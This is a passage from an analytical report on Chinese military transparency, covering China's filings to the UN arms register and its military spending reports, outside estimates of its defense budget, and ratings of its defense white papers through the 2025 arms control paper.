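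The United States has arguably done worse than China. SIPRI's 2023 survey found no American spending report after the one for 2015. The United Nations document of 2024 includes a simplified American report that arrived on April 22 of that year, but the United States was missing again in 2025. For data years 2016 to 2024, China has five known reports and the United States has one.

A count of UN filings measures whether a government takes part in a UN procedure, which can differ greatly from how much it discloses overall. According to CSIS, the United States publishes enough budget detail at home for researchers to find and correct for items that its defense budget leaves out, such as nuclear weapons spending under the Department of Energy. China publishes a yearly total and little about how it is divided, so few analysts would consider the American military budget harder to study than the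 Chinese one.

Russia's missing reports may have more to do with war. According to SIPRI, Russia reported its spending for 2020 but had filed nothing for later years by the end of 2023. The report for 2021 was due two months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia also filed no arms register report for 2022, having previously missed only the one for 2011, and in the same round it stopped sending arms transfer data to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. China's missing spending reports do not coincide with any comparable event. They began well before the recent rise in tension with the United States, and they alternate with reports it filed.

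Both China and the United States have missed reports to the arms register. The United States filed its report on 2019 late, had not reported on 2020 by the end of 2021, and missed the 2022 round. An American official told SIPRI that a staff shortage caused the 2022 lapse, and in 2023 the United States filed reports on both 2021 and 2022. China also filed its report on 2022 in 2023, but it has not explained why it missed the report on 2020.

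### How many states report

Participation in both instruments peaked for data year 2001, for which 124 states reported to the register and 81 filed the spending report. The register stayed above 100 reports a year through data year 2006 and then fell. China resumed reporting to the register just as participation by other governments was declining. The table includes late reports where SIPRI or the UN has counted them.

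| Data year | Arms register | UN spending report |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 124 | 81 |
| 2019 | 40 | 44 |
| 2020 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 70 | 64 |
| 2023 | Fewer than 67 | 57 |
| 2024 | 67 | 62 |

The figures for 2024 come from *Follow-up on Resolutions and Decisions Adopted at the Previous Session* (Ebo, 2025), which Adedeji Ebo, a senior UNODA official, presented to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025. He welcomed the increase in both totals over the year before. Still, only about a third of the UN's 193 members had filed with either instrument. That is a good response for such a request, since most of the Secretary-General's other reports to the committee drew fewer than ten replies. Even among the 47 sponsors and co-sponsors of the resolution that asks every state to report to the register, ten had not sent a report in time.

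Published totals differ slightly, mostly because they were counted on different dates. SIPRI counted 70 register reports in the 2023 round, while UNODA counted 72. Three late spending reports raised the total for the 2024 round from 54 to 57. The date also matters for individual countries. "China has not reported on 2022" was a fair reading of the public record in December 2023 but is wrong now, so a statement that a report is missing should include the date the record was checked.

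The recovery after 2021 followed an effort by UNODA to bring governments back. Most of the register's increase in 2023 came from ten more states in the Americas reporting, while the growth in spending reports was spread across several regions. Europe still supplies the most reports to both. It filed 37 of the 70 register reports on 2022, compared with nine from Asia and Oceania together. China has been a good participant in the register compared with its neighbors. It was one of only five Asian states, out of 28, that reported for 2017.

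Totals also count every state's report equally. Of the 62 spending reports in the UN's 2025 document, eight were nil reports and seven gave a single figure. The 43 states that reported on 2020 made up 25 percent of world military spending, because the two largest spenders, the United States and China, did not report. One more report from China would therefore add more to the instrument than a dozen from states with small forces. Filed reports can also be incomplete. Russia's register report on 2020 omitted an estimated 19 combat aircraft that other sources had recorded.

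### Why China files one report more regularly than the other

The work involved cannot explain why China doesn't report its military spending to the UN. It has been able to use the single-figure form since at least 2019, and it already publishes a defense budget every March (1.91 trillion yuan for 2026). The UN also reminds governments repeatedly. In 2025 it sent a formal request in February and emails in March and April, and it held an online workshop on filling in the forms. Wezeman and Wezeman suggest that changes of personnel, poor institutional memory or lack of money may explain why states report in some years and not others. Those explanations are plausible for a small foreign ministry, but less plausible for a government that prepares the register report almost every year.

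Secrecy is a stronger explanation for the missing reports, though it also fits the facts imperfectly. China's short UN reports divide spending among personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment, which the yearly budget announcement does not, so China discloses less when it skips a report. But its 2019 defense white paper gave this breakdown for 2010 to 2017, which covers most of the longest gap in its UN reports. China also filed a report for 2024, which shows equipment taking 42.4 percent of spending, the highest share in any year for which CSIS has figures. If China had skipped reports to hide its arms purchases, it would have had good reason to skip that one.

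The behavior of other states may matter more. Nine of the ten largest arms exporters reported to the register for 2022, so a large exporter that doesn't report is conspicuous, and SIPRI singled China out when it missed a year. Failing to report military spending is less conspicuous, because four of the five largest spenders (China, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia) had not reported for 2022 when SIPRI counted. This explanation fits China's record on both arms and spending reports better than secrecy or workload does, but it is an inference, since Chinese officials have not acknowledged that any spending reports are missing.

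## How complete and accurate the reported figures are

China's military reports are incomplete, but there is much less evidence that China has filed invented numbers. Its arms export reports name the buyer and the number of weapons but rarely the model, and they omit at least two sales that other sources confirm. Its spending reports divide the total into three parts, and the official budget probably leaves out about a quarter of what China spends on its military.

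### What a Chinese arms return contains

The UN received China's return for 2013 on July 28, 2014, eight weeks after the deadline, and printed it in an addendum that September. The return is short enough to reproduce almost in full.

| Category | Exports China reported for 2013 |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | Bangladesh 44, Chad 30, Tanzania 24 |
| Armored combat vehicles | Ghana 28, Cameroon 11 |
| Large-caliber artillery | Laos 131, Pakistan 24, Cameroon 12, Tanzania 12 |
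| Combat aircraft | Bangladesh 12 |
| Attack helicopters | None |
| Warships | Bangladesh 2 |
| Missiles and launchers | Thailand 1,218 |

The form has a column for describing the weapons. China used it once, to note that Pakistan's 24 artillery pieces included 6 multiple rocket launchers. Readers can't tell whether Bangladesh's 12 fighters were modern or old, or how many of Thailand's 1,218 items were missiles rather than launchers. By contrast, the U.S. Department of State's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* for 2017 gives the model of the tanks it lists, with 28 M1A1s for Morocco and 7 for Egypt. But the UN requires only a number for each category, so China's blanks are within the rules.

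China's 2013 return also omitted small arms, the weapons China already held and those it bought from its own factories. The UN's index of returns shows the same three gaps for 2019. The small arms figure China apparently gave for 2017 therefore looks like an exception. In 2013, the Chinese expert in the UN group reviewing the register opposed making small arms a full category.

Background information can be nearly useless even when a government supplies it. For 2017 the United States reported buying eight warships from domestic shipyards but did not name them. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, used the list of ships on the US Navy's website to find that the eight ranged from a 260-tonne patrol vessel to a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier. China publishes no comparable regular account of its purchases and no national report on its arms exports,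 so its UN return is often the only official source.

China's return for 2017 fell short of even the minimum. Wezeman found that it listed missiles or launchers exported to Pakistan but gave the number as "Not declared". Sweden wrote "Classified" in the same category that year, and Australia withheld the number of missiles it had imported from the United States, but the American return gave that number as four. Readers could not find China's missing number this way because Pakistan filed no return.

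Governments are probably more secretive about missiles because missiles are ammunition, and the size of a stockpile indicates how long a country could keep fighting. The UN still asks for the number. A government that writes "Not declared" instead of omitting the line at least lets readers know that a transfer took place and that a figure is missing.

China's returns are sparse, but they have added to what outsiders know. According to Wezeman, a substantial part of what generally secretive states such as China and Russia have reported was new to the public or more precise than other sources.

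### Three frigates for Algeria

If the exporter's and importer's entries match in a mirror comparison, the figure can be false only if both governments made the same mistake or coordinated. If the entries differ, a third source can help show which is right. The usual one is SIPRI's arms transfers database, which draws on official statements, company information, news reports and other open sources.

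Exporters and importers rarely report the same figures. In September 2015 SIPRI compared the returns then available for 2014 and found 50 cases in which the exporter and the importer had both filed a return. The numbers matched in 5 cases and differed in 6. In the other 39, only one of the two governments had listed the transfer.

China's sale of three frigates to Algeria, delivered in 2015 and 2016, shows how the method works when the returns are silent:

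| Source | What it shows for 2015–2016 |
|---|---|
| China's returns | No entry for the frigates |
| Algeria's returns | None; Algeria has never reported to the register |
| SIPRI's database | Three frigates from China |

China filed returns for both years, so the omission is a gap within its reports. Frigates fall under the register's definitions, since Category VI begins at 500 tonnes and a frigate is far larger. China also has no general policy of leaving out warships, since it had listed the two for Bangladesh in 2013. Wezeman and colleagues found the same kind of gap for six combat aircraft that China delivered to Sudan in 2017 and 2018. Sudan has never reported to the register either.

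Wezeman suggests that such gaps may arise because someone made a mistake in compiling the return or because the two governments agreed to leave the sale out. The second reason is plausible for Algeria. Russia also left two submarines it exported to Algeria in 2018 out of its return, so Algeria may have asked both suppliers not to report its naval purchases. Two cases are thin evidence, though, and China's return would still be incomplete if the omission was agreed.

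China's omissions are not unusual among large exporters. SIPRI's researchers found these errors in other returns:

| Exporter | Error in the return |
|---|---|
| United States | Reported 20 F-16 fighters delivered to Egypt in 2013, when it had delivered 8 before suspending most military aid |
| United States | Omitted 18 attack helicopters delivered to South Korea in 2017 |
| Russia | Omitted up to 15 combat aircraft and up to 15 attack helicopters delivered to Egypt in 2017 |
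| United Kingdom | Reported 8 Typhoon fighters delivered to Saudi Arabia in 2014, when the manufacturer reported 11 |
| United Kingdom | Omitted three frigates delivered to Oman in 2013 and 2014 |

The F-16 entry is the clearest false statement in the table, because it records 12 aircraft that had not left the United States. It was almost certainly a clerical error, since other public reporting showed that deliveries had stopped. The British government explained that its Typhoon figure was a yearly average based on export licenses. Both governments publish enough elsewhere for researchers to catch such mistakes. A similar mistake in a Chinese return would be harder to find, so the list of known Chinese errors may be short partly because there is little to check China's returns against.

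China's report of "nil" imports for 2013 may be accurate, even though SIPRI ranked China the world's fourth-largest importer of major arms that year, because SIPRI's database covers equipment that the register does not. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) lists aircraft engines, ship propulsion systems and radars among the things China still buys abroad, and none of these belongs to a register category. To show that China's return was false, someone would have to identify a particular aircraft, ship or missile that arrived in 2013 and that the register covers.

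### Why the figures have become harder to check

Mirror comparison works only if the buyer also reports, and most buyers don't. In 2017, half of all exporters' entries (153 of 306) concerned sales to countries that had filed nothing. The most serious gap for checking China's figures is Pakistan, China's main customer, which filed returns for almost every year through 2015 but has filed none since. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, calculates from SIPRI's data that China supplies 80 percent of Pakistan's arms imports and 27 percent of Algeria's.

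A new Pakistani return would show less than the old ones, because Pakistan has moved from importing finished weapons to building them under license. Suppliers generally leave kits and components out of their returns, and buyers may treat the finished weapon as a domestic purchase. According to the Takshashila Institution, Pakistan bought 373 of the 600 tanks China sold between 2015 and 2025. If Pakistani factories assembled some of those tanks from Chinese parts, both governments could leave those tanks out of their returns without breaking a rule.

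This gap can be large. Between 2002 and 2018, India acquired about 252 Su-30MKI fighters from Russia, which became the backbone of its air force. India reported importing only 72 of them, and Russia reported exporting only 52. Indian factories assembled or partly built most of the rest, which is probably why neither country reported them.

The register also no longer shows most of China's own build-up. In the 1990s and 2000s, outsiders could follow much of it through the reports of Russia and Ukraine, which sold China ships and missiles. China has since learned to make most of what it needs, and it fell from the world's fourth-largest arms importer in 2016–2020 to the twenty-first in 2021–2025.

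China's spending reports suggest how much the register now misses. China reported that equipment made up 42.4 percent of its military spending in 2024. Applied to that year's official budget of 1.67 trillion yuan, that share comes to roughly 700 billion yuan, or almost $100 billion. The register contains no Chinese data on what domestic factories delivered for that money.

Some governments call the register discriminatory because reporting data on domestic purchases is still optional. In 2019, a UN expert group discussed giving these data a higher status but could not agree on a change.

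### What the spending reports show

In 2007 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that China would report its military spending to the UN and promised "basic data". The reports have remained basic, dividing spending into three categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Each category made up about a third of spending in the first reports. Equipment's share had risen to between 37 and 41 percent by 2017–2020, according to *Ten-year review of China's defence budget* (Su and Liang, 2023).

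The rising equipment share fits China's stated aim of modernizing its forces, and it means that more of each year's increase goes into weapons than an even split would suggest. But China reports equipment under a single heading, which does not separate ships from aircraft or missiles, or the development of new weapons from the purchase of existing ones. The UN's simplified form has separate columns for procurement and for research and development. China also publishes no detailed prices for military goods, as CSIS points out, so analysts cannot use the total to calculate how many ships or aircraft it paid for.

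### From the official budget to SIPRI's estimate

China announced a defense budget of 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025, or about $249 billion. SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion, which is $87 billion or 35 percent more. The gap varies slightly with the exchange rate used, since CSIS converts the same budget to $245–247 billion.

Other estimates are close to SIPRI's. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) estimates $341 billion for 2025. The US Department of Defense wrote in 2025 that China's real spending may be 32 to 63 percent above the official budget. Applied to the 2025 budget, that range gives roughly $330 billion to $405 billion. In 2002 the department thought real spending might be four times the official budget. Either China's budget has become more complete since then or the early American estimates were too high, and probably both are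 true.

SIPRI works from the top down, starting with the official budget and adding military spending that falls under other headings. Its definition of military spending includes pensions, research, military space activities and any paramilitary force trained and equipped for military operations. The largest addition that China itself publishes is for the People's Armed Police, an internal security force under the Central Military Commission, which also commands the army. The central government budgeted 178.8 billion yuan ($25.1 billion) for the force in 2025, and CSIS notes that many analysts think it costs considerably more. SIPRI also adds spending on the coast guard and on research that the defense budget leaves out.

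Much of this comes from China's own documents. For its 2021 estimate, SIPRI listed among its sources Ministry of Finance pages on the government budget, the armed police, and science and technology. So China publishes the central government's spending on the armed police, even though it leaves that spending out of its defense budget.

CSIS also lists smaller omissions, including parts of the space program, mobilization funds, recruitment bonuses for college students and the running costs of provincial bases. Other items inflate the reported figure because many other countries would not count them as military spending. China's defense budget covers offices and assistants for retired senior officers, and it initially pays for disaster relief, which civilian agencies are supposed to reimburse.

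SIPRI has also revised its estimate downward. *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su 2021) replaced a method dating from 1999 and put spending for 2019 at 1.66 trillion yuan, which was 142 billion less than the old method gave but still about 38 percent above the official 1.2 trillion. For 2022, Su and Liang put the gap at 489 billion yuan, or 33 percent. Because the official budget is too low by a fairly steady proportion, it is a much better guide to growth than to total spending.

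That steadiness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the official budget makes up about three-quarters of SIPRI's estimate. The rest includes items on which China publishes little, especially research and development. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) reviewed the SIPRI and IISS methods and concluded that their treatment of research had the most room for improvement. IISS assumes that 10 percent of the budgets of Chinese government research institutes serve defense, and the laboratory thinks the real share is probably much higher. If so, these estimates are too low.

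### Why another estimate reaches $471 billion

Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham estimate that China spent the equivalent of $471 billion on defense in 2024, far more than SIPRI's figure even for 2025. Most of the difference comes from how they convert yuan into dollars. They do this once at the market exchange rate and once at purchasing power parity rates, which are meant to reflect what the money buys in China.

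| Item, 2024 | Billion yuan | Billion dollars, market rate | Billion dollars, purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defense budget | 1,670.0 | 232.0 | 321.0 |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Coast guard | 19.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Defense construction | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Military pensions and family support | 267.2 | 37.1 | 79.2 |
| Additional research and development | 250.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
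| Total | 2,396 | 333 | 471 |

The $471 billion estimate exceeds China's official budget by $239 billion, of which $101 billion comes from added items and $138 billion from adjusting for purchasing power. Without that adjustment, the total is $333 billion, close to SIPRI's estimates. Military pay illustrates the difference in purchasing power. A Chinese sergeant earns about 7,300 yuan a month, or $1,014 at the 2024 market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, while an American sergeant with similar experience earns about $2,730. If the two do comparable work, 2.7 yuan of military pay in China buys what a dollar buys in the United States.

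Applying a rate like that to the whole budget would greatly exaggerate it, because China doesn't get the same discount on everything. Fravel and colleagues divide the official budget into the three categories that China reports and convert each at its own rate. For personnel, they average military wages with consumer prices. For operations, they combine world prices for fuel, an economy-wide rate for ammunition, and consumer prices for maintenance and supplies. For equipment, they use the World Bank's rate for machinery and equipment. That rate was 9.3 yuan to the dollar in the 2017 price survey, when the market rate was 6.8, so a yuan spent on equipment buys less than the market rate implies. They can make this calculation because China reports the three categories separately, though the breakdown is crude.

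The equipment rate is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a survey of machinery in general, and China publishes no weapon prices that would show whether a destroyer or a fighter is cheap there. If Chinese shipyards build warships for much less than American ones do, the $471 billion estimate is too low. The three researchers reply that advanced weapons depend on imported parts or on costly efforts to replace them, and that low wages save little on either. They also present their figure as one point in a plausible range.

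Their added items are also uncertain. China publishes its spending on the armed police and on defense construction, but the other three items rest at least partly on estimates and make up about three-quarters of the 726 billion yuan added. Doubling the figure for additional research alone would raise the total by $35 billion.

They wrote mainly to rebut much higher claims, such as a US senator's statement in 2023 that China probably spends close to $700 billion. They argue that such estimates include items outside the defense budget for China but not for the United States, and then use an exchange rate that greatly overstates China's spending. US spending in 2024 comes to $1.23 trillion with veterans' benefits and the coast guard included, or $1.32 trillion with all of the Department of Homeland Security. On these totals, China's spending is 36 to 38 percent of the American level. About 30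 percent of China's spending falls outside its official defense budget, compared with 31 to 36 percent of US spending. The comparison leaves out nuclear warhead materials and separately funded space and intelligence programs.

### China's reply, and whether the figures are false

The Chinese government responds that its budget is open and its military burden is low. In a March 2024 headline, which Fravel and colleagues quote, the defense ministry called the country's defense spending "open, transparent, reasonable and appropriate".

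The outside estimates support the claim about the burden. Even by SIPRI's higher figure, China spent 1.7 percent of its gross domestic product on its military in 2025, compared with 3.1 percent for the United States, 2.3 percent for India and 7.5 percent for Russia. The share would be about 1.3 percent by the official budget. But this share measures only the burden on China's economy, and its neighbors have to plan for what the money buys. China's spending rose 62 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, and CSIS calculates that it now exceeds that of the next 22 Indo-Pacific countries combined.

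China's claim of openness is harder to defend, though other large spenders also hide a lot. India pays for its paramilitary forces through its home ministry and reveals little about its spending on space and nuclear weapons. SIPRI estimates that about 79 percent of Russia's national defense budget was classified in 2025. SIPRI marks its figures for four of the ten largest spenders as estimates: China, Russia, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia. The United States, whose off-budget military costs are mostly public, is not among them.

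The UN lets each government judge whether its paramilitary forces count, so China can leave the armed police out of its UN reports without breaking a rule, even though the Central Military Commission commands them. Omitting pensions and military research is harder to justify, because the UN's recommended definition of military spending lists pensions and its reporting forms have a place for research. If the totals China sends to the UN follow its official budget, as the similar breakdown in its 2019 white paper suggests, they fall short of that definition.

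A report would be false if China misstated the spending it included. Estimates like SIPRI's cannot detect this because they start from the official budget. Counting China's weapons is the closest thing to an independent test. Fravel and colleagues find that China has fewer modern combat aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than a country spending nearly $700 billion a year should have. This makes a huge understatement unlikely, but counting weapons could not reveal one of $20 billion or $30 billion.

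## How much the defense white papers disclose

Besides its reports to the UN, China published ten defense white papers between 1998 and 2019. Researchers at the US National Defense University scored the first six and found they became modestly more open over time. China's 2008 paper disclosed about as much as those of India and most of Southeast Asia, and much less than those of Japan and South Korea. The 2010 paper scored lower. China appears to have published no defense white paper since July 2019.

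### The ten papers

In the mid-1990s China expanded its military position in disputed parts of the South China Sea and tested missiles to intimidate Taiwan. Other governments began asking it to be more open about its forces. *Assessing Chinese Military Transparency* (Kiselycznyk and Saunders 2010) reports that China at first resisted, arguing that openness helps strong countries at the expense of weak ones. It then published a white paper on arms control in 1995 and one on defense in 1998. Asian and Western officials praised both and implied that they wanted more, which led China to publish a new defense paper every two years.

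The first nine rows of the table follow a summary by China's defense ministry, reproduced in *China Defense White Papers* (Erickson 2019). The last row draws on *China's 2019 Defense White Paper* (Charon and Monteiro da Silva 2019), a study from the French defense ministry's research institute.

| Paper | Published | Chinese characters | Some of the new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | July 1998 | 22,000 | First full account of defense policy |
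| 2000 | October 2000 | 24,000 | Detailed policy on Taiwan |
| 2002 | December 2002 | 28,000 | Makeup of the forces, including the number of aircraft in an aviation regiment |
| 2004 | December 2004 | 31,000 | A cut of 200,000 troops |
| 2006 | December 2006 | 25,000 | Nuclear strategy; a chapter on the armed police |
| 2008 | January 2009 | 30,000 | A chapter on each service; 30 years of spending figures |
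| 2010 | March 2011 | 29,000 | Building military trust, including with Taiwan |
| 2013 | April 2013 | 15,000 | Names of the 18 main army formations; size of the navy and air force |
| 2015 | May 2015 | 9,000 | Military strategy, with more weight on the sea |
| 2019 | July 2019 | 27,000 | Results of the military reforms that began in 2015 |

Some American sources count one more because they include the 1995 paper on arms control.

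### How a paper gets its score

American officials tend to treat their own country's disclosures as the standard, and Chinese officials reply that a weaker country should not have to meet it. Kiselycznyk and Saunders wanted a standard that neither government had chosen, so they started from a common format for Asian white papers that Choi Kang, a South Korean defense analyst, had proposed to a regional group of security experts in 1996. They defined military transparency as giving other countries enough information about a state's forces and policies to judge whether the forces fit the state's declared goals.

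Kiselycznyk and Saunders divided the contents of a white paper into 19 categories, each rated none, low, medium or high, and wrote the rating criteria before reading the papers. Broadly, a paper that only lists the relevant facts rates low, one that describes them rates medium, and one that also analyzes them rates high. Two people rated each paper and settled their differences by going back to the wording of the criteria. In borderline cases they chose the lower level.

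The category for armaments has the most concrete criteria:

| Level | What the paper contains |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing about weapons |
| Low | General types, such as fighters or patrol vessels |
| Medium | Particular models, such as the F-16 |
| High | Models and the number of each, such as 150 F-16s |

China's 2008 paper lists the navy's destroyers, frigates, minesweepers and nuclear-powered submarines by type. It describes "third-generation" aircraft as the core of the air force's fleet, supplemented by modified second-generation aircraft. It rates low because it doesn't name any models. If it had named China's main fighters and warships, it would have rated medium. Japan's paper of the same year rates high because it gives the number of aircraft, vehicles and ships in service, along with specifications for individual vessels.

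### China's scores from 1998 to 2008

The next table summarizes the ratings that Kiselycznyk and Saunders gave China's 2008 paper.

| Section (number of categories) | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security environment (3) | Mostly medium; low on internal trends | Describes world and regional trends but little about trends at home |
| National security goals (2) | Medium | Lists most goals without ranking or explaining them |
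| General defense policy (2) | High on doctrine; medium on missions | Explains nuclear strategy and joint operations, but not what units would do |
| Major areas of concern (3) | Low to medium | Names disputes and separatist movements with few details |
| Current defense posture (4) | None on total personnel; low on force structure and armaments; medium on command | No figure for the size of the armed forces |
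| Defense management (3) | Medium on the overall budget; low on planned purchases | Three broad spending headings; no named weapons |
| International activity (2) | Among the best in the region | Lists exchanges, exercises and peacekeeping missions |

Kiselycznyk and Saunders rate China low on the remaining category, budget trends, in one passage and medium in another. Their criteria support the low rating, because a medium rating requires some indication of the direction of future budgets, and China published only past and current figures.

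Across the six papers, Kiselycznyk and Saunders found "a gradual but modest increase" in transparency. The ratings for doctrine and missions rose fairly steadily. China began giving more detail on foreign exchanges in 2000 and on its command structure in 2006. The ratings for force structure and armaments stayed low throughout, and the budget information hardly changed from one paper to the next. The rating for the size of the armed forces fell sharply in 2008, when the paper gave no figure. Every earlier paper had given one, usually when announcing cuts. Kiselycznyk and Saunders suggest that the government may have been planning another cut and had not settled the number.

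Some smaller disclosures also disappeared. The 2002 paper described the structure of the air force in detail, and the 2006 paper had a chart of the command system, but neither reappeared in later editions. Chinese officials may think of each paper as an update to the previous ones. Australia, Brunei and Singapore have also published updates, but they told readers to use them alongside the original document. China has not done so, so readers cannot tell whether an old figure is still accurate or the government no longer endorses it.

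The 2008 paper took its spending breakdown from the report China filed with the UN in September 2008. An appendix listed China's arms imports and exports for 2007 in the UN arms register's seven categories. China had therefore compiled the data for a register report on 2007, but SIPRI's later surveys do not show whether it filed one.

### China and its neighbors

Kiselycznyk and Saunders applied the same criteria to papers from 13 other Asia-Pacific governments, eight of them in Southeast Asia. China's 2008 paper was roughly as open as most of the Southeast Asian papers. Indonesia and the Philippines did better, largely because they wrote more frankly about threats to their security, including domestic ones. Like China's, most Southeast Asian papers included little information on weapons or budgets.

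The papers from Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were more transparent than China's in five of the seven sections. Japan's and South Korea's were the most transparent, and Japan was the only country to rate high in all four categories covering current forces. India's was about as transparent as China's overall, though in different categories.

Whether China's record looks normal or poor therefore depends on which countries it is compared with. Chinese officials have compared China with weaker states. Kiselycznyk and Saunders argue that Australia, India, Japan and South Korea were a fairer comparison because China had the region's largest defense budget by 2010. China's lead in spending has since strengthened that argument. But democracy alone may not explain the difference in openness, because India is a large democracy and its paper was no more open than China's.

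India's rating partly reflects the study's scoring rules. Its paper broke down the defense budget by service (army, navy and air force), which is useful to neighboring countries, but the criteria required a breakdown by function, such as personnel and procurement. India also publishes a separate budget report, which the study did not count.

### What the scores leave out

The study considered only white papers, which hurt Australia most. Kiselycznyk and Saunders thought Australia's paper was remarkably candid about strategy, but it scored low in several categories because Australia puts its budgets and equipment plans in other documents. The United States doesn't publish a defense white paper, so the study could not rate it.

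The omission makes China look less open than it is on some subjects, and closer to Australia and India than it is on others. China's military newspaper, journals and academy textbooks contain a good deal about doctrine, training and organization, which the scores don't count. But *How Transparent is the PLA?* (Saunders and Kiselycznyk 2010) points out in a summary of the study that on budgets, force structure and modernization, the white paper contained everything the government made public. The gap between China and the other two countries on those subjects was therefore wider than the scores suggest.

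A government sometimes gets a low rating because it has little to report, rather than because it is hiding something. Australia wrote almost nothing about internal threats because it faced few, and Vietnam had no peacekeepers abroad to describe. Adding up the ratings would also mislead, because it would give a thorough list of joint exercises the same weight as a thorough list of weapons, and a worried neighbor would learn far more from the weapons list.

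The most important limit of the scores is that they measure how much a government discloses, not whether it is true. Kiselycznyk and Saunders did not check any government's statements against other sources, because that would have greatly enlarged the work and made the ratings more subjective. A government could in principle earn a high rating with an invented inventory. China's 2025 claim about its yearly UN spending reports shows that white papers can contain errors.

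### The later defense papers

In *Chinese Military Transparency*, Saunders and Rustici (2011) applied the method to the 2010 white paper and rated it lower than the 2008 edition, so the rise in ratings from 1998 to 2008 did not continue. The 2010 paper had relatively little new data, less about military capabilities and modernization than earlier papers, and nothing on specific weapons or nuclear forces.

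Collins and Erickson listed what they thought the 2010 paper should have covered. Their top item was an anti-ship ballistic missile, which the US Navy believed had reached an early operational stage in late 2010. The list also included a January 2010 missile interceptor test, a new advanced fighter and China's first aircraft carrier. When journalists asked about the carrier at the launch, one of the officers presenting the paper avoided the question. Some items were unfair, such as the military's evacuation of Chinese citizens from Libya, which took place only a month before publication. But the anti-ship missile had been in development for years, and China had tested the interceptor more than a year before the paper came out.

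In 2013 China switched from general surveys to papers on a single theme. The first, on how it uses its armed forces in peacetime and war, was half the length of its predecessor but disclosed more hard facts. It named the army's 18 main formations for the first time, identified types of missile in service, and put the navy at 235,000 people and the air force at 398,000. The International Institute for Strategic Studies had just estimated 255,000 for the navy and 300,000 to 330,000 for the air force. If both were counting the same units, the best-known outside estimate of the air force was at least 68,000 too low, which is good evidence that a Chinese white paper can contain information new to foreign specialists.

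*China's Military Strategy*, published by China's State Council Information Office in 2015, was nearly the opposite. None of its six chapters is on spending, and the trade publisher Shephard Media noted at the time that it avoided details of weapons and budgets. But it was unusually direct about strategy. It called on the military to abandon the "traditional mentality that land outweighs sea" and announced that the navy would add the protection of open seas to its work near the coast, though it didn't give the number of ships the navy would have. Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché who has followed the papers since 1995, considered this a major change for a military that the army had long dominated.

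China's 2019 white paper returned to a general survey and restored a chapter on defense spending, with tables of the totals and their breakdown. A Chinese news report, SHINE's *China says it will never seek hegemony in national defense white paper*, says it also included information on China's base in Djibouti and its construction in the South China Sea. The Indian newspaper Business Standard called it perhaps China's most transparent defense paper, but found little in it that was new to analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* found no detail on missiles except that the DF-26 had entered service. The federation itself estimated that China had deployed about 70 DF-26s.

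The 2019 white paper stresses that defense spending fell from 5.43 percent of gross domestic product in 1979 to 1.26 percent in 2017. The comparison is accurate but misleading. Charon and Monteiro da Silva object that China's economy grew so much over those years that spending rose enormously even as its share of GDP fell.

More than seven years have passed since China's last defense white paper, published in 2019. The previous longest gap was four years, between the 2015 and 2019 editions. In November 2025 the government still counted ten defense papers, and there is no sign of an eleventh as of early December 2026. In May 2025 it published a white paper on national security, which CSIS's *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy* describes as the first official policy document on security and defense since 2019. That paper covers national security as a whole, including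 domestic risks and development, and is not part of the defense series.

### The arms control paper of November 2025

On November 27, 2025, the State Council published its first white paper on arms control since 2005. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) compares it with the two earlier ones.

| Year | View of the world | Main subjects | How China presents itself |
|---|---|---|---|
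| 1995 | Cautiously hopeful after the Cold War | Weapons of mass destruction; cuts in conventional forces | A reliable force for peace, restrained at home |
| 2005 | At a crossroads, with new threats | Adds missiles, an arms race in space, landmines and small arms | A constructive supporter of treaties |
| 2025 | In deep crisis | Adds cyberspace, artificial intelligence and technology controls | A leading promoter of arms control |

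The paper blames much of the crisis on "a certain country", a phrase that recurs in the official English version and can only mean the United States. The earlier papers did not assign blame so directly. The chapter on new technologies is the largest addition, and Mokry takes it as a sign that China wants to help write the rules in these fields rather than only defend existing ones.

China's basic positions have barely changed in thirty years. All three papers present its forces as defensive and its nuclear arsenal as the minimum it needs, and repeat the pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Mokry mainly criticizes the 2025 paper for avoiding foreign demands for more openness about China's fast-growing nuclear arsenal. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, this expansion became public only after China's previous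 statement of nuclear policy.

Chinese commentators presented the 2025 paper as unprecedented transparency, pointing to China's voluntary notices of missile launches and its closure of old nuclear weapons plants. Advance notice of a launch does reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding. But Mokry notes that these are long-standing policies, and repeating them gave foreign governments little new information. Officials have not explained why the paper came out in 2025. The first two papers were ten years apart, and the same interval would have put the third in 2015.

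### Reassurance, publicity or deterrence

Saunders and Rustici report that Senior Colonel Chen Zhou of China's Academy of Military Science, who coordinated the drafting of the defense papers for years, listed three purposes for them: building confidence abroad, raising awareness of defense at home, and deterring adversaries. Zhao Dexi, who helped write the 2019 paper, emphasized the first. Beijing Review (2019) describes him as wanting to ease the doubts of countries that had come to believe in a "China threat".

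Foreign analysts tend to be more critical. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Highlights from China's New Defense White Paper*, on the 2015 edition, calls the series mainly a public relations tool. Charon and Monteiro da Silva also see the papers as attempts to shape foreign opinion, but add that the texts reveal how China's leaders see the world. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published an analysis of the 2010 paper that also treated the series as messaging but gave China some credit for the effort.

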